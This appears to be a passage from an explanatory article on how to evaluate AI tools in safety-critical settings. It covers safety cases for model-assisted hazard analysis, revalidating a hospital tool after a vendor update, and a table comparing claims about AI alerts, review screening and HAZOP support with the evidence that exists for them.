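Companies in several industries also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British law requires nuclear sites to have them, and chemical plants with large quantities of dangerous substances must submit similar safety reports. If a model contributed to the hazard analysis, the company should explain in the safety case what the model did and why its omissions don't matter. A statement that an engineer reviewed the output would be weak evidence, and it would be stronger to show that two teams finished their own hazard lists before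 seeing the model's.

### What an update should trigger

*Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that many products rely on another company's AI, which that company may update after the product's release. In its discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility of rerunning the same benchmarks after a change and asks what should happen when the provider makes the change. None of this is required yet, but hospitals and plants can write notice periods and fixed versions into their contracts.

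Changes to the instructions, the documents searched or the alert threshold can affect results as much as a new model. After any of these changes, the hospital should rerun its saved local cases, including those from the silent trial, and compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version got 1,900 of 2,000 cases right and the new one gets 1,920. The new version may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 others. A doctor should read those 30 cases before the switch, because one could be a missed heart attack.

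If the new errors include a serious one, or if many answers have changed, the next step is a short silent trial. Staff may also need another period of supervised use, since they have learned when to distrust the old version and the new one may fail on different cases. The hospital needs a new trial on outcomes when it changes who uses the tool or what they use it for, or when the answers differ so much that the old trial's results no longer apply. A clinic can't run a new trial for every update, so it should keep the earlier version available in case monitoring shows a problem.

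### Three claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from a language model reduce treatment failures among primary care patients within 14 days | Local tests, a silent trial, and a randomised trial with roughly 139,000 people | One randomised trial with 9,691 patients and an older model, which found no clear benefit |
| A screening tool can replace one of two human reviewers without changing a review's conclusions | Independent tests of recall on similar topics, silent runs beside several live reviews, and a comparison of the combined results | Tests by otto-SR's developers, including 96.7% recall across five reviews, but no published independent test |
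| A HAZOP team finds more real hazards if it consults a model after finishing its own list | Repeated runs, silent runs on real projects, and a trial that randomises teams, with experts confirming hazards without knowing who found them | Desk studies, including one in which 19 to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, but apparently no field trial |
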